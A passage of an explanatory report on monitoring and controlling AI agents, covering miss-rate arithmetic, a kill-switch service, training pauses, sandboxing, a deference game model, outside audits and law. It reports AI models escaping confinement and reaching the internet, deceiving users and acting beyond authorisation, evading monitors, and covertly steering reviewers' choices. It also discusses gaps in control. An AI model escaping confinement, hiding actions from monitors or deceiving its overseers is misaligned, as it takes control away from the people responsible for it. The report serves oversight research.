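The guidelines call for "high recall", which means a low miss rate. The required rate depends on the rest of the argument. Suppose a training run will include 100,000 attempts at tasks, and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of missing an attempted escape. If the model never tried to escape in 10,000 realistic tests, the developer can be about 95% confident that it will try fewer than 30 times during the run. The miss rate then has to be below about 0.17%. To confirm that, the developer would have to stage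 about 1,750 escapes and the monitor would have to catch every one. If the model recognised half of the 10,000 tests as tests and the developer discards that half, the upper limit on attempts doubles to 60, and the developer needs about 3,500 staged escapes.

Software can stage thousands of escapes, so this is demanding but possible. It is harder to show that the staged escapes resemble what the model would try. The argument also has to cover the people who receive the alerts. Pistillo and colleagues note that Apollo Research has planted failures in real agent records to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Clinical laboratories in the United States already undergo such tests. They have to process samples without knowing the results, which the regulator does know, and they face sanctions if they fail to take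 part properly.

OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside the company or by customers, so a model can have a safety case for its training but none for its later use. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, better containment will require substantial computing power and slow down training.

### Stopping a run in time

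In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can halt research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher's job requests an identification number. Any job in which agents run must have a link to an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the software that runs the model, and that software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
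3. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, Control Room marks it as terminated and denies its later requests.
4. If Control Room itself breaks down, every job loses access to its model.

A job can keep producing output for at most 35 seconds after the order to stop, because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take three or four actions in that time, compared with about 900 in the two and a half hours that OpenAI needed after a person began reviewing the September alert.

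However, the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system orders the stop. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, staff investigated a correct alert and decided to let the test continue, so a faster switch would have made no difference. Automatic pauses avoid the wait for a human decision, but every false alarm then causes lost work. Because the design ensures that a fault can't leave agents running unsupervised, a fault in one service can also halt research across the company.

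Control Room can act on misconduct only if a monitor detects it. OpenAI says it now monitors its leading models in most settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an earlier pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. This is some of the best evidence that a company's coverage figures need an outside check.

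### Pauses in 2026

A monitoring threshold is useful only if crossing it changes what the company does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a formal trigger, but it is based on capability rather than monitoring error. If a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability during development, OpenAI requires safeguards at that stage, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

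During 2026 OpenAI halted work several times:

| When | What OpenAI halted | Reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| By July | Internal access to a model built for long tasks | Failures that its tests had not caught | Limited access with new monitoring |
| August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Time to strengthen containment and monitoring | Resumed after two weeks |
| 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | Resumed on 1 October |
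| Late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception, and actions beyond what users had authorised | Withheld, with GPT-6.2 Astra released later |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first case, in which the company turned the failures it had seen into new tests, began to monitor whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the August pause.

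The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of agents attack its own research environment. The agents found ways to escape their confinement, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the faults and concluded that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a weaker claim than having found no exploitable route at all, and OpenAI alone decided that it was enough to resume training.

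The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows that poor test results can stop a release. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it part of the normal course of business because users would not have liked the model, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to stop. None of these cases shows whether a company would pause because its monitor's miss rate had slowly risen from 5% to 15%, if it had no incident to cite when explaining the pause to investors.

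### Slowing development

Slower development gives an operator more time to observe each model. If people review 50 records a week and a new model arrives every ten weeks, they read 500 records per model. If those records are chosen at random and show no misconduct, the operator can be about 95% confident that misconduct occurs in fewer than 0.6% of records. If models arrive every 20 weeks, the limit falls to 0.3%. The operator also has more time to repair faults before they carry over to a new model. But slower releases don't stop drift between releases, for instance when agents already at work copy one another's shortcuts.

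Some people in the AI industry support slowing down. Pistillo and colleagues quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic as writing, in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that there was much more to do to ensure alignment training keeps up with capabilities. Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed the open statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic has since delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, and says the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

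In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. A week before the proposal was published, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers to agree on the improvements in monitoring needed before each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

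Altman and Brockman want to define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on up to p<sub>n</sub>, then

perplexity = (1/(p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>))<sup>1/n</sup>.

For two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

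Some evidence supports linking this measure to monitoring, since OpenAI's researchers found that models which predict text better also reason better without writing out their reasoning. But OpenAI's Pachocki acknowledges that the figures are difficult to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable through reinforcement learning without crossing a threshold. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code.

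The main objection to pacing is that a company that slows down alone may fall behind. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. Governments have a similar problem, since they increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to national security. A common rule would remove the disadvantage, but OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Some critics distrust the motive for pacing. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* refers to accusations that leading companies are slowing AI progress, and raises the question of whether they want safety or control of the market.

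Nobody has shown by experiment that a slower pace keeps AI systems under control. The argument for a slower pace is based on calculations about review, on control theory, and on the observation that monitorability fell from one recent model to another.

### Decisions that stay with people

A narrower policy would limit how much AI research is directed by AI systems. In September 2026 OpenAI said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement unless it can be done safely. Pistillo and colleagues propose a more specific rule that companies list the decisions they reserve for people, such as approving a large training run, deploying a model internally or weakening the oversight of agents. Companies would also report every case in which an agent made such a decision anyway. Anthropic is considering human approval for certain decisions but has not said which.

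Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Eliminating that wait would make the sessions finish up to five times as fast, which gives a company a strong incentive to take people out of the process. Requiring human approval only for a short list of decisions would slow work much less than requiring it at every step.

Requiring a person's approval also doesn't guarantee that the person exercises their own judgement. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial at Anthropic in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. They therefore suggest that companies submit deliberately flawed proposals and count how many the responsible staff reject. If staff reject 90% of these proposals but only after long study, the company also learns how much time it must allow for each decision.

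### Limiting what an agent can do

An operator needs less transparency if the system can't do much harm. OpenAI now trains its leading models in restricted environments that are isolated from the underlying computers, on a cluster cut off from the internet. Its strongest models continually try to get out. OpenAI loosens these restrictions once employees use a model for practical work and let it reach the wider internet, code and internal messages. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring.

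Restricting what agents are permitted to do can raise the miss rate an operator can tolerate. In the earlier example, agents committed 1,000 bad acts in 100 days, and the operator needed a miss rate of about 0.005%. Suppose only 1% of the agents have permission to do anything irreversible, and these agents misbehave no more often than the others. The number of irreversible bad acts falls from 1,000 to 10, and the tolerable miss rate rises a hundredfold, to about 0.5%. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the agents with the most permissions may also do the hardest work, where misconduct could be more common.

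Restrictions fail if the agent can get around them, and OpenAI says it learned from the Hugging Face incident not to rely on confinement alone. Restrictions also make agents less useful. An agent without internet access can't look up current documentation, and one that has to request every permission will spend much of its time waiting.

Making actions reversible leaves the agent more freedom. If a company keeps deleted files for two weeks, a reviewer who finds the deletion after eight days can still restore the files. Anthropic's reviewers, who almost always finish within a week, would then be fast enough for this kind of harm. The company has to store more data, and it still has to notice the deletion. The method also doesn't work for harms that can't be undone, such as leaking a document.

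### Systems that defer to people

Designers can give an agent a reason to ask before it takes a risk, instead of restricting it from outside. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) analyses this approach mathematically. In the model, a finished agent proposes an action at each step, and the way it chooses proposals stays fixed. An added layer decides whether to carry out the proposal or ask a person. At the same moment, the person decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

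| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The person can approve or replace it, or shut the agent down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, the person can't override an agent that chooses to act, so safety depends on whether the agent chooses to ask instead. They designed the model this way to represent situations in which people can't follow every step.

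Their first theorem assumes that the two players are in a Markov potential game. In such a game, each player's long-run value has a shared part and a private part, and players can't affect their own private part:

agent's value = shared part + a part that depends only on the person's strategy

person's value = shared part + a part that depends only on the agent's strategy.

Suppose the agent switches from asking to acting in one situation and gains 2 points. Its private part hasn't changed, so the shared part must have risen by 2, and the person gains those 2 points too. But the person's private part could still fall. If being asked was worth 3 points to the person for some separate reason, the switch would leave them 1 point worse off. Overman and Bayati therefore add an "ask-burden" assumption, roughly that asking burdens the person and isn't valuable in itself. Under both assumptions,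 if the agent benefits from acting more independently, the person isn't harmed.

In the second theorem, the players share one reward, which falls when the agent breaks a safety rule or when either player spends effort on asking or overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that some safe pair of strategies needs the least oversight of all safe pairs, and that neither player can do better by switching from it to another safe strategy. Under a further mild condition, a large enough penalty for violations leads to the same solution.

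They tested the idea in a simple grid with patches of lava. The original agent took a short route through the lava. The simulated person knew nothing about the goal and could only choose at random among moves that avoided immediate danger. The agent learned to ask near the lava, the person separately learned to oversee there, and the agent reached its goal without a violation. In a second experiment, two language models with 30 billion weights played the agent and the person in simulated office and household tasks, where an unclear instruction might lead an agent to give the wrong guest access to a smart lock. Training reduced the number of safety violations.

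Overman and Bayati designed the model for accidents and excessive trust, not for an agent that works against its operator. Deference in the model also still depends on monitoring. They present the assumptions as specifications that a designer has to meet, and a designer can meet them only by penalising violations, which someone first has to detect. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for asking, which always prevents a violation, and 100 points for a detected violation. If the trainer detects every violation, the agent should ask whenever the risk is above 1%. If the trainer misses half of them at random, the agent should ask only above 2%, and doubling the penalty would restore the 1% threshold. If the trainer always misses one kind of violation, no penalty will teach the agent to ask about it.

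### Outside assessors

Companies that judge their own monitoring have a conflict of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal activity of models during training, and Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers.

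Apollo's part is the most relevant to the limits of monitoring. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six will spend four months checking four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. The team will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions.

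Many safety researchers consider the access too limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These limits matter because the failures before the Hugging Face intrusion were partly failures of communication among staff, which looking at the monitoring software wouldn't reveal. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

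Experience so far suggests that outsiders find things that companies miss, as METR and Redwood did with the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. But outsiders' reports may tell the public little. Pistillo and colleagues say that most of the decisive evidence was redacted in METR's assessment of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic, and that a planned check of how much computing power goes to safety was dropped midway. They conclude that voluntary arrangements probably won't be enough, though they work for Apollo, which has an interest in this kind of assessment.

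### Legal duties and incident reports

Pistillo and colleagues also review the law. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to produce safety frameworks and reports, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to share reports on their models with the EU's AI Office. These duties cover some misconduct inside a company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to comply with California's law and the EU's rules. It covers internal use "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

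Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed rules mostly do not require companies to give specific information about how much research and review they have handed to agents. The White House accord of September 2026 covers outside checks, and OpenAI says it agreed in the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. In the same month, California approved a law on independent verification organisations. In November, a state agency recommended also requiring companies to report how autonomously their agents do research.

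Governments could use such reports to decide when to step in. Pistillo and colleagues suggest watching the time between an agent's action and the human response, because a sudden increase would show that reviewers are overwhelmed. Two bills introduced in Congress in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give members of the US cabinet emergency powers. Without current figures on monitoring, the government would have little evidence for deciding whether to use those powers.

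Incident reports are valuable because they describe misconduct that nobody staged. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It also faces a lawsuit from California, whose attorney general counts 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Legal pressure gives companies a reason to prevent such incidents, but it may also discourage them from looking for any. Punishing only discovered misconduct can favour companies that are good at appearing innocent, as it can with AI systems. A law could reduce that advantage by punishing concealment more severely than the incident itself and by letting independent assessors search company records for unreported incidents.
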